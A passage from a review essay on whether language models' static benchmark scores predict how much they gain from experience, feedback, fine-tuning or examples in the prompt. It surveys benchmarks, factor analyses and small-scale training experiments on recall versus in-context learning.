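This is exactly the score Opus reached. The same calculation gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a ceiling of about 35 and a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of 0.82 hours. Both models therefore took about 50 minutes to get halfway to their ceilings, and Opus scored higher because its ceiling was higher. A short $t_{\text{mid}}$ doesn't mean a model gains many points per hour.

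The ceiling can be very uncertain even when the forecast is good. The curve fitted to GLM-5.1's two-, four- and eight-hour scores has a ceiling of about 66, higher than Opus's, and a $t_{\text{mid}}$ of six hours. It predicts a 12-hour score of 37.5, and the model scored 37.4. But the model's scores up to that point don't show where it would level off. Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the fitted ceiling as an absolute limit.

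They explain the curve by supposing that each part of a task a model has solved helps it to solve others. If $x$ is the share of the ceiling it has reached, progress depends both on what it can build on ($x$) and on what is left to do ($1-x$):

$$\frac{dx}{d\log t}=\beta x(1-x)$$

Solving this equation gives the curve. But other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the good fit is only weak evidence for this explanation.

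The five models ranked in the same order after two hours as after 12. Their scores at two hours also correlate at 0.77 with their gains over the next ten hours, although five models are too few to establish a relation. Harness settings also affected the ranking. Opus mostly had a context window of a million tokens, while the others had 200,000 to 256,000. On a subset of 42 tasks, the larger window raised Opus's score after 12 hours by 4.4 points, more than its overall lead of 2.9 points over GPT-5.5.

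Zhu and colleagues compared how fast models learn from a similar start by selecting 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points out of 100. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Newer models also tend to score higher on static benchmarks, so this is some evidence that static accuracy and gain rise together from one generation to the next. However, models with equal scores near zero can still differ in knowledge, because one may be a small correction away from a working program while another has barely started.

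### Learning or more attempts

A best-so-far score can't fall, and it can rise by luck alone. Peak scores in the text games have the same weakness. With no memory between episodes, Opus 5 averaged 36.6, but its average peak was 53.4, so counting only the best of several tries added about 17 points without any learning.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether luck could explain their curves by running Opus 4.8 in two ways for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks. It scored 43.0 when it worked continuously and 36.1 when it started afresh every two hours and kept the best of its six results. Luck across repeated attempts therefore doesn't explain the 6.9-point difference.

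Learning may not explain all of the continuous run's advantage, because that run also kept its files. The restarted model had to rebuild a working solution each time before it could improve on it, so some of the advantage is saved work. A third condition, in which the model kept its files but lost its notes and the record of earlier feedback, would help separate the effect of learning from the effect of saved work. The comparison also covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether stronger models benefit more from experience.

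### Feedback on professional work

The *Continual Learning Exam* consists of 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one task, a company still uses an old version of a processor design. The model first works out which later bug fixes matter to the company, then uses that list to explain errors in a counter, and adapts the fixes to the old design. At the last two levels, it checks the design's security and writes a notice for customers. Each level has 27 criteria on average, and a model that misses any of them fails that level and all the remaining ones.

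The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and harness on all 600 levels twice. In the first run, a model had one submission per level. In the second, if a model failed a level, the researchers told it which category of criteria it had missed and let it submit once more. The share of levels cleared rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Opus 5 in Claude Code had the best result in both runs, with 42.2% in the first and 47.7% in the second. Sonnet 5 in the same harness improved more, from 27.0% to 40.2%.

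Scores in the first run correlate at 0.94 with scores in the second, but only at 0.25 with the gain between runs (95% interval -0.26 to 0.65). The weak relation is surprising because the scoring should favour strong models. A model must pass one level to reach the next, so the same improvement in its chance of passing each level adds more to its score when that chance is already high. For example, a model with a 60% chance of passing each level it reaches would clear 28% of all levels on average. Raising that chance to 70% would add 11 percentage points, and raising it from 70% to 80% would add 15.

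The second submission turned few failures into passes. At the first level, which every model attempts, the median pass rate rose from 55.0% to 62.5%. If the failures had been bad luck and each retry had the same 55% chance of success, the rate would have reached about 80%. The small improvement could come from the extra try, the feedback or both. The researchers point out that measuring how much models benefited from remembering earlier tasks would require another run that erased their memory before each task.

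The harness mattered more than the feedback. Six models took the exam in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the second run, they cleared 28.2% of levels on average in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 5.5 points from the second submission in Hermes-Agent but lost 1.3 in OpenClaw.

Six models took both the exam and the text games, so the exam also serves as an outside check on the games. The models' best first-run exam scores correlate at 0.68 with their peak scores in the games and at 0.40 with their gains. With six models, neither correlation differs reliably from zero, and models from different companies took the exam in different harnesses.

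### The same tasks with and without experience

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same tasks with and without earlier experience, as Wang and colleagues did with Twenty Questions. It used 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. In independent work, the harness erased the model's memory before each task, much as on a static benchmark. In sequential work, the model kept its context, received feedback after each task and could write reusable instructions, called skills, for later tasks. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the five fields.

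| Model | Independent | Sequential | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 55.7 | 64.1 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.2 | 61.2 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.0 | 27.9 | 7.0 |

GPT-4o started about 35 points behind the other two models and gained about as much as they did. The independent scores were enough to predict that it would finish last, but not how much it would improve. The comparison covers only three models, and GPT-4o is the only weak one.

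The written skills added little. Guan and colleagues compared two models with and without them on three of the fields. The models averaged 46.9 when they worked on tasks independently, 58.2 when they worked on them in sequence with skills, and 58.5 when they worked in sequence with only context and feedback. As in the text games with Kimi K3, keeping the original record worked at least as well as summarising it.

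Some of the gain may also come from learning what kind of answer the grader accepts. On healthcare questions with short, fixed answers, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%, with and without written skills. It seems unlikely that feedback on a few dozen questions taught the model enough medicine to explain that increase.

### Separate puzzles and interactive games

The ARC Prize Foundation runs benchmarks of both static puzzles and interactive games. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The model has to do some learning within each puzzle, but nothing carries over to the next one. In ARC-AGI-3, the model enters a small game without instructions and must act to find out what the controls do and how to win. Its score depends on how few actions it needs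 compared with people.

Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 when they introduced the benchmark in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. Mowshowitz also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

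The adapted setup raised Astra's score by about 30 points, more than three times the margin by which Astra trailed Fable. Ranking these two models by interactive learning therefore depends partly on the harness used with each. Li and colleagues add that ARC-AGI-3 depends on vision, so a model can fail because it misreads the screen.

In March, models that did very well on many static tests could do almost nothing in these games. But that gap narrowed sharply within eight months, so it is poor evidence that static accuracy and interactive learning are permanently separate abilities. Scores may have risen because models became better at learning in general or because developers trained them on similar games.

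## Correlations across many models, before and after equal fine-tuning

Few tests of learning cover more than 20 models, which is why even LearnArena's strongest correlation with a standard benchmark was barely distinguishable from zero. Standard benchmark scores exist for hundreds or thousands of models, so researchers can measure the correlations between those benchmarks much more precisely. One study also ranked 61 models before and after giving them all the same training.

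### How a table of scores yields a general factor

Suppose a table has one row per model and one column per benchmark. An analyst first puts the columns on a common scale and correlates every pair of them. The next step is to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, which statisticians call the first principal component. Its share of the total variance shows how well a single number per model can replace the whole row. If all $K$ benchmarks correlate with one another at $r$, the share is

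$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The share of variance that one component explains depends partly on the number of benchmarks, so shares aren't directly comparable between tables with different numbers of benchmarks. With a correlation of 0.72, one component explains 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks and 79% in four. With four unrelated benchmarks, it still explains at least 25%.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, using data from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. They used factor analysis, which sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark, including noise, and looks for factors that explain the correlations between benchmarks. They kept only factors that were stronger than those found in random data. This left one factor, which explained 75% of the variance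 and correlated with every benchmark at more than 0.76.

Krakauer notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that in tests of people, the first component typically explains only 40% to 60% of the variance. Language models therefore look more one-dimensional than people, but this may partly reflect the range of model sizes. Almost any two tests will correlate strongly across a set that includes both tiny and very large models, just as vocabulary correlates with height among schoolchildren of different ages.

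### Size, release date and specialisation

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines the effect of model size, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. One factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks shared, and parameter count accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. The thesis concludes that the factor is a proxy for size. However, controlling for size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so models of the same size still tended to be good or bad at many tasks.

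The thesis also proposes a different statistical model, which yields two large factors (41% and 36% of the shared variance) and a smaller one (14%) instead of the dominant factor. It attributes the change to including model size, but a version without size produced almost the same three factors. Both versions use a transformation that stretches the score scale near both ends. Whether there is one general factor or several therefore seems to depend partly on how the analyst scales the scores. The proposed model predicted scores on new tasks slightly better than an older method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

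Release date has a similar effect to size, because newer models tend to do better at everything. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA-Diamond, two mathematics tests and a coding test), and the first component explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time, the first component still explained 77%.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers build specialised reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following months, and 64% among four later ones. With only four models, four unrelated benchmarks would give about 60% on average by chance, so the last figure is compatible with no general factor. The low figure could also be a ceiling effect, because recent leading models score close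 together near the top of several of these benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. When Krakauer added new models without dropping the earlier ones, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

A second argument for specialisation rests on the correlations that remained after Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark table. Seven of the ten were negative, and the average was -0.24. Removing the component would by itself produce an average of about -1/(5 - 1), or -0.25, because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so what remains of each model's scores must sum to roughly zero. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Hard mathematics and hard science questions still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and coding at 0.53, which suggests that some models really are relatively better at one pair than the other.

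### Whether the factor includes learning

None of these results shows that learning belongs to the general factor. Each table has only one score per model and benchmark, and calculating a gain requires two. The benchmarks in Krakauer's analysis and in the thesis consist of separate questions, so they don't measure final level after practice either. To find out whether learning belongs to the factor, an analyst would have to add scores from a test of learning and see how strongly they correlate with it.

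Haznitrama and colleagues came close to doing this with three tests adapted from human neuropsychology. One of them, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, involves learning from feedback. The player matches cards according to a hidden rule (colour, shape or number) and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses needed, so someone who makes two mistakes and then five correct matches scores 5/7, or 0.71. Another test involves completing visual or symbolic patterns, and the third involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without repeating earlier searches.

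Across ten models, the combined score on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks (95% interval 0.50 to 0.97). This gives some support to the idea that static accuracy predicts learning, but the correlation for card sorting alone could be weak. An image version of the pattern test had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09).

Card sorting isn't a pure measure of learning either. When weaker models saw the cards as images, most of their errors came after they had found the right rule. The models either drifted from it or returned to a rule that the feedback had shown to be wrong.

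### Giving every model the same training

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured final level after training for many more models than most tests of learning cover. Their method has four steps:

1. Test 61 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks with no examples in the prompt.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, giving every model the same training questions (up to 50,000).
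3. Train each copy for five passes at three different learning rates, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of questions.
4. Test the resulting 1,464 models, rank the 61 models on each benchmark, and calculate Kendall's tau for all 276 pairs of benchmarks.

For the fine-tuning they used LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

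Before fine-tuning, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. After fine-tuning, it was 0.76, or 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It changed most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions to which the model must write its own answers, whose average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of only 0.55 before fine-tuning, compared with 0.84 after.

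After equal fine-tuning, the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among the Qwen models alone. A model's results on one benchmark therefore predicted its results on the others well. This is evidence of a general factor in the scores models reach after fine-tuning, which analyses of ordinary benchmark scores couldn't provide.

Noise in the scores explains part of the disagreement before training, but not most of it. When Zhang and colleagues counted statistically insignificant differences as ties, agreement was 0.58 before training and 0.77 after.

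### Unequal preparation for the test

Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to differences in the models' training data, some of which resembles particular benchmarks much more closely than the rest. A weaker model can therefore outscore a stronger one because it has had more practice with that kind of question. Fine-tuning every model on the same thousands of practice questions should remove most of this advantage.

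The published NQ-Open rankings, which the researchers adjusted within the margin of error, give some support to this explanation. They include 24 base models (fresh from pretraining) and versions that their developers had trained further to follow instructions. The two versions share their pretraining, so a large gap between them must come mostly from later training. By our calculation, the two versions were on average 12 places apart before fine-tuning and 5 afterwards. For example, Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and its instruction-tuned version 24th before fine-tuning on NQ-Open, and they ranked 3rd and 4th afterwards.

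Unequal preparation can't be the whole explanation, though. The eight Pythia models differ in size but all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so none had seen more test-like material than the others. Yet the average agreement between benchmarks for this family rose from 0.25 to 0.88 after fine-tuning, more than for any other family. Small models often score close to random guessing before fine-tuning, so their order is mostly chance. They may also not answer in the format a benchmark expects. Fine-tuning can fix both problems even if every model was equally unprepared.

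Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, had some of the same effect. Average agreement between benchmarks was 0.61, a little over a third of the way from 0.52 to 0.76. Some of the rise probably comes from models learning the answer format, which de Wynter found early examples can teach before they teach the task. Zhang and colleagues regard examples as a weaker form of preparation than fine-tuning.

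### What scores before training predict

A tau of 0.76 between benchmarks after training shows that they rank the trained models similarly, but not that scores before training predict scores after it. Even if training reversed the order of the models on every benchmark, the benchmarks could still agree perfectly. To know whether starting scores predict final scores, we need the correlation between the same models' scores on the same benchmark before and after training, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

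From the published NQ-Open rankings, we estimate a Spearman correlation of about 0.63 between models' ranks before and after fine-tuning. Starting rank therefore predicted final rank moderately well, but with some very large errors. Qwen1.5-14B rose from 50th place to 14th. Before fine-tuning, it ranked below Pythia-410M, which has about a thirty-fifth as many parameters and finished 58th. Starting ranks probably predict final ranks better on most of the other benchmarks, because NQ-Open's rankings agreed least with the rest before fine-tuning.

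A model's ability to predict ordinary text was a better guide for some models. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects a model's average error in predicting each piece of a text, on documents from Wikipedia, arXiv and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. All the documents dated from 2025, after the release of every model in the study. For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning agreed with benchmark results after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78, so it ordered 89% of model pairs correctly. (The researchers left out the Gemma models because their software measured perplexity unreliably for them.)

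For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but make models worse at predicting general text, and the size of both effects varies between models. A base model's perplexity depends much less on whether the model has been trained on a particular kind of question. Perplexity is also a static measurement, so a static test can predict a model's final level after fine-tuning quite well. The perplexity results and the rankings both concern that final level, so they don't show which models gained most.

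### Models of similar size

The agreement after training is much weaker among models of similar size. The table gives the average tau between benchmarks within each size group with at least five models.

| Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 |
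| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Equal fine-tuning improved agreement between benchmarks in every group, but a tau of 0.28 still means that two benchmarks rank 36% of model pairs in opposite orders. Much of the overall agreement comes from comparing models of very different scale. Among models whose developers published the amount of training data, pretraining compute varied about 5,700-fold and correlated positively with the first principal component. For the Yi models, which used similar amounts of pretraining compute, agreement was only 0.30 after fine-tuning. Small differences between similar models are also harder to measure, so noise explains some of the disagreement.

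The results may not extend to today's leading models, which are far larger than the 61 in the study, all from before 2025. Of the 24 benchmarks, 22 only require a model to choose between given answers. Zhang and colleagues also excluded five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, so their conclusions apply to tasks on which fine-tuning usually works. The study doesn't show how models rank when they learn from rules, feedback or their own attempts.

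### Whether prompting and fine-tuning favour the same models

Zhang and colleagues tested their 61 models both after fine-tuning and with examples in a prompt. They compare rankings only between benchmarks, so they don't report whether the models rank in the same order under both methods.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared what the two methods do inside 18 models. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded how fine-tuning changed these numbers for many inputs, then separated the average change, which is the same for every input, from the part that varies. On 17 standard tasks, they kept only LoRA's average change and still got 85% of the gain.

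Gröger and colleagues then trained only a constant adjustment of this kind, one list of numbers per layer. Average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, compared with 74.5% for LoRA. They conclude that a pretrained model usually already has the ability a task requires, and that fine-tuning mainly switches it on. This would help explain why a base model's perplexity predicts its fine-tuned results so well.

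The evidence for the constant adjustment is somewhat more mixed than the 85% result implies. Removing the average change from LoRA still left 61% of the gain, and two other ways of removing it left 75% and 84%. The average change and the remainder can apparently each produce most of the improvement alone. In one test, the model had to memorise an arbitrary table that assigned a word to each letter of the alphabet. The average change kept only 64% of LoRA's gain there, although a constant adjustment trained directly on the table did as well as LoRA. No model could have known this table beforehand, so high scores after fine-tuning on familiar tasks may be a poor guide to how well a model can learn new facts.

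The effect of examples in the prompt depended more on the particular input than LoRA's did, and the average change they caused was almost unrelated in direction to the one caused by LoRA. A model that responds well to fine-tuning may therefore not respond well to examples. But both methods could still favour the same models, for instance if both work better in larger ones. To test this directly, researchers would have to correlate the models' gains from examples with their gains from fine-tuning on the same tasks.

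Very long pretraining could also make a model harder to fine-tune, so that its benchmark scores kept rising while its ability to adapt fell. Gröger and colleagues studied 15 saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, from early pretraining to the finished model. After only 9 billion tokens of pretraining, a constant adjustment raised accuracy on three text-classification tasks from 57% to 86%. On science and specialist questions, fine-tuning did not help until the model had been pretrained on more than 100 billion tokens.

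Once one version of the model could do a type of task with this adjustment, every later version could too, including those trained on almost 4 trillion tokens. This doesn't support the idea that longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder. But the experiment covered only one model and used very small adjustments, so heavier fine-tuning might have a different result.

### Separating a specific link from general capability

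If most benchmark scores rise and fall together, a correlation between any two of them may reflect only general capability. Dai and Fan (2026) addressed this problem in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They asked 205 models to count the items in strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. In 77 models that can answer with or without extended reasoning, the median change in capacity from turning reasoning on was zero.

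The researchers chose counting because every item affects the answer but none of them shows the total so far. They suggest that long tasks are similar, since the next step may depend on everything that came before. If so, counting capacity should be related to the task horizon reported by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

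An invented example shows how partial correlation can test this. Suppose counting capacity correlates at 0.6 with general capability, 0.75 with task horizon and 0.5 with a coding benchmark, and that task horizon and the coding benchmark each correlate at 0.8 with general capability. The partial correlations between counting and the other two, controlling for general capability, are

$$\text{task horizon: }\ \frac{0.75-0.6\times0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.8^2)}}=0.56\qquad \text{coding: }\ \frac{0.5-0.6\times0.8}{\sqrt{(1-0.6^2)(1-0.8^2)}}=0.04$$

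The correlation between counting capacity and coding almost disappears after controlling for general capability, because it arises mostly from more capable models doing better at both. Most of the correlation with task horizon remains, so counting capacity helps predict task horizon even among models of equal general capability.

Dai and Fan found that counting capacity remained correlated with METR's task horizon after they controlled for general capability, while its correlations with knowledge and coding benchmarks were weak or came only from general capability. METR's measure was the only public benchmark that remained correlated, which could be due to chance because they checked several. Dai and Fan also say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.

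Counting doesn't measure learning, because the model gets no examples or feedback and has nothing to carry over from one string to the next. But researchers could use the same calculation to test whether static accuracy predicts final level on a learning test for reasons other than scale. They would need about 30 models, more than most such tests include, to have a good chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5.

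## Training experiments that separate recall from learning in context

Finished models differ in size, training data and much else, so correlations between their scores can't show why benchmark accuracy and the ability to learn new tasks sometimes diverge. Researchers can investigate the causes by training small models and changing only the data. In some of these experiments, a model became more accurate on the tasks in its training data while getting worse at learning new tasks from a prompt.

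### A plus sign with a new meaning

Suppose a prompt contains three sums and an unfinished fourth: 2 + 3 = 6, 4 + 4 = 9, 1 + 6 = 8, 5 + 2 = ?. A model that recalls addition from its training answers 7, while a model that learns the rule from the examples (add the numbers, then add 1) answers 8. In recall, the model uses the examples at most to identify which familiar task to perform. If the prompt had used ordinary addition, recall and learning would have produced the same answer, so most benchmark questions can't distinguish them.

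In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 examples of an altered form of addition and marked each answer against both the ordinary rule and the altered one. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each rule.

| Examples in the prompt | Matched ordinary addition | Matched altered addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 |
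| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 |

One or two examples of an altered rule made GPT-4 much better at ordinary addition, apparently by helping it to recognise the task as a sum. Someone who tested it with only two examples would conclude that it couldn't learn the altered rule, although it usually could with 16.

Random labels have a similar effect. Earlier researchers had found that models classify text almost as well when the examples carry random labels as when they carry correct ones, which suggests that the models recall a task they already know. Those researchers used at most 32 examples. When Lin and Lee used more, the models made more errors because they began to learn the random labels.

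### How recall and learning combine

Lin and Lee explain these results with a mathematical model of an ideal predictor, one that makes the best possible use of its training data. They assume that training tasks come in groups of similar tasks. In this model, examples in a prompt change how probable each group is, which is recall, and move the predictor's estimate within each group towards the new task, which is learning.

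In a simplified case, half the training tasks multiply a number by about 2 and half by about 5. The multipliers in each group have a standard deviation $\sigma_w$ of 0.2, and the outputs contain random error with a standard deviation $\sigma_y$ of 1. A prompt then gives $k$ examples of a new task, multiplying by 3. Every example has an input of 1 and an output of 3. For another input of 1, the ideal prediction is

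$$\hat{y}=\sum_m p_m\,\frac{w_m+3k\delta}{1+k\delta},\qquad p_m\propto\exp\left(-\frac{(3-w_m)^2}{2(\sigma_w^2+\sigma_y^2/k)}\right)$$

where $w_m$ is the centre of group $m$ (2 or 5), $p_m$ is the probability that the new task belongs to that group, and $\delta=\sigma_w^2/\sigma_y^2$, here 0.04.

| Examples | Probability of the "times 2" group | Estimate within that group | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
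| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 2.04 | 2.59 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 2.14 | 2.15 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 |

After four examples, the predictor assigns almost all its probability to the "times 2" group, but its estimate within the group has barely changed. Its prediction is further from 3 than with no examples. The predictor needs 25 examples to get halfway from 2 to 3.

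Lin and Lee use the term "early ascent" for error that rises and then falls as a prompt includes more examples. GPT-3 showed this pattern on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee suggest that a few examples can make a model recall the wrong skill. For instance, they gave GPT-3.5 an English question with its Korean translation, followed by a second English question to translate. It answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it.

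The equation also shows how accuracy can rise while learning slows down. Suppose the multipliers in each training group have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.2. An ideal predictor is more accurate on familiar tasks because they vary less. But $\delta$ falls to 0.01, so the predictor needs 100 examples instead of 25 to get halfway to 3. Real language models may not follow this equation closely, since it assumes ideal training, simple linear tasks and examples without errors.

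### Learning that appears and later fades

If the training tasks multiply by exactly 2 or exactly 5, $\sigma_w$ is zero. Given a new task that multiplies by 3, the ideal predictor settles on 2, however many examples it gets. Yet models trained on a fixed list of tasks often learn new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) argues that they do so because they have not yet finished memorising the training tasks.

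The tasks are linear regressions, in which a hidden list of numbers determines how several inputs combine into one output. The prompt gives some inputs with their outputs, and the model must predict the output for a new input. A model gets the lowest error on training tasks by memorising them and averaging them, with the most weight on those that fit the examples best. It gets the lowest error on new tasks by fitting a new rule to the examples.

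Turnbull and Simon calculate that a simple model first predicts from the average training task, then approximates the fresh-rule solution, and finally memorises the list. Its error on training tasks falls throughout, but its error on new tasks falls and then rises. In one simple neural network, the error on new tasks fell between about 100,000 and a million training prompts and rose again after about 10 million, which a test on familiar tasks alone would not have shown.

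Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer Transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models, on sets of 256 regression tasks. They left some sets as randomly drawn and adjusted others so that kurtosis, one measure of how the tasks were distributed, matched that of a perfect bell curve. All the models came close to the fresh-rule solution early on. Models trained on the unadjusted sets then began to memorise, while those trained on the adjusted sets kept generalising for the whole run. A partial adjustment delayed memorisation. Every set had the same number of tasks, so the difference came from how the tasks were distributed.

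In another experiment with a simple network, adding training tasks reduced the error on new tasks but increased it on the training tasks, because a longer list of tasks is harder to exploit. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained Transformers on random sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. They also found that the variety of training data determined whether the models memorised or generalised, and that different parts of the network produced the two behaviours.

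Adding examples to the prompt doesn't always help a model that has specialised too much. According to the mathematical analysis in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025), longer prompts reduce some sources of error on unfamiliar tasks but increase the error caused by memorised tasks.

However, a model can memorise its training tasks without getting worse at learning new ones. *In-Context Benign Overfitting* (2026) finds the same trade-off in standard linear regression, where better learning of new tasks comes with worse recall of old ones. But in a variant that requires selecting the relevant features, larger models memorise the training tasks more faithfully and also do better on new ones. The paper adds that recall and learning both improve with scale in practice. If so, static accuracy could predict final level well across models of very different sizes, even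 if recall and learning conflict while a single model is being trained.

### How stable the training data are

A fixed list of tasks is an extreme case of predictable data. In ordinary text, some facts stay the same for decades and others differ from one document to the next. Ku, Griffiths and Chan varied this stability across 819 training runs of small, four-layer Transformers in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025).

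In one of their tasks, each of 1,623 handwritten characters had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two labeled characters, one of which matched the character the model had to label. The model could copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training. The researchers varied how often the labels changed during training and how often the labels in the prompt were correct.

They then tested the models on prompts with newly assigned labels, so that copying and remembering could give different answers. They measured a model's preference for context as

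$$S=\frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{context}}+E_{\text{weights}}}$$

where $E_{\text{context}}$ is the model's error if the prompt is right and $E_{\text{weights}}$ is its error if the mapping from training is right. A model with errors of 0.1 and 0.9 has a score of 0.9, so it relies mostly on the prompt.

The models relied on the prompt when labels changed often and the prompt was reliable. When labels almost never changed, the models usually relied on their weights, but if the prompt was always correct, they kept copying labels from it even when labels never changed. A second task, predicting points on a wave from ten examples, showed the same general pattern. A model that relied entirely on its weights could know all 1,623 original labels and still get only half of the newly assigned ones right, which is no better than guessing.

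The models first used whichever strategy was easier to learn. Copying one of two labels from the prompt is easy and memorising 1,623 is hard, so models with stable labels started by copying and gradually shifted to memory. Singh and colleagues had described this fading of in-context learning in 2023. On the wave task, learning a typical wave was easier than learning how to fit a new one, so the models started with memory and shifted to context. By using only 100 characters, Ku and colleagues could also make models start with memory and later switch to the prompt.

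Longer training can therefore increase or reduce a model's reliance on context. The score covers only cases where the prompt conflicts with the model's weights. A model that relies on its weights in those cases may still be able to use the prompt when its weights don't contain the answer.

### Familiar functions for unfamiliar tasks

A model can use every example in the prompt and still fail to learn a new kind of rule. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, from scratch, each on one type of mathematical function (linear functions, quadratic functions or small neural networks). A model trained on linear functions could learn a new linear function almost perfectly from examples, but when given examples of a quadratic function, it behaved like a linear function fitted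 to them. Models trained on several types of function tended to use whichever of those types had the lowest error.

A model can sometimes do a task that looks new without learning a new rule. For example, if a prompt labels positive reviews "foo" and negative ones "bar", the model can label a new review by finding a similar one in the prompt and copying its label. Wang and colleagues trained models on a similar task with numbers. More variety in the training labels helped the models use labels they had never seen, but it didn't help when the underlying rule changed from linear to quadratic.

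They then tested whether Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, could sort words into ten classes by a random linear rule applied to the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Its accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing, except when the prompt repeated the same pairs of words and classes, which let it copy the answer and do much better. The low accuracy is weak evidence about how the model would handle useful new tasks, because to a person the prompt would look like an arbitrary list of words.

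The same model, Llama-3-8B, did learn a more natural rule in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, by Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026). Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with the label "Baz" or "Rud". A straight line at some angle separates the two labels when the pairs are plotted on a graph. The model reached similar accuracy whether it learned from examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning on the same examples.

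Familiar rules still influenced the model's answers, much as models' own definitions of toxicity influenced how they labelled online comments. The model's answers implied a line that was too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60 degrees. Both errors were towards 45 degrees, where the label depends only on which number is larger. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the model followed that pattern and ignored the numbers.

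These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wang and colleagues. A line at 30 degrees is a new rule if the model was trained only to compare numbers, but a familiar kind of rule if its training included straight lines in general. Whether a model is selecting a known function or learning a new one therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the functions it already knows.

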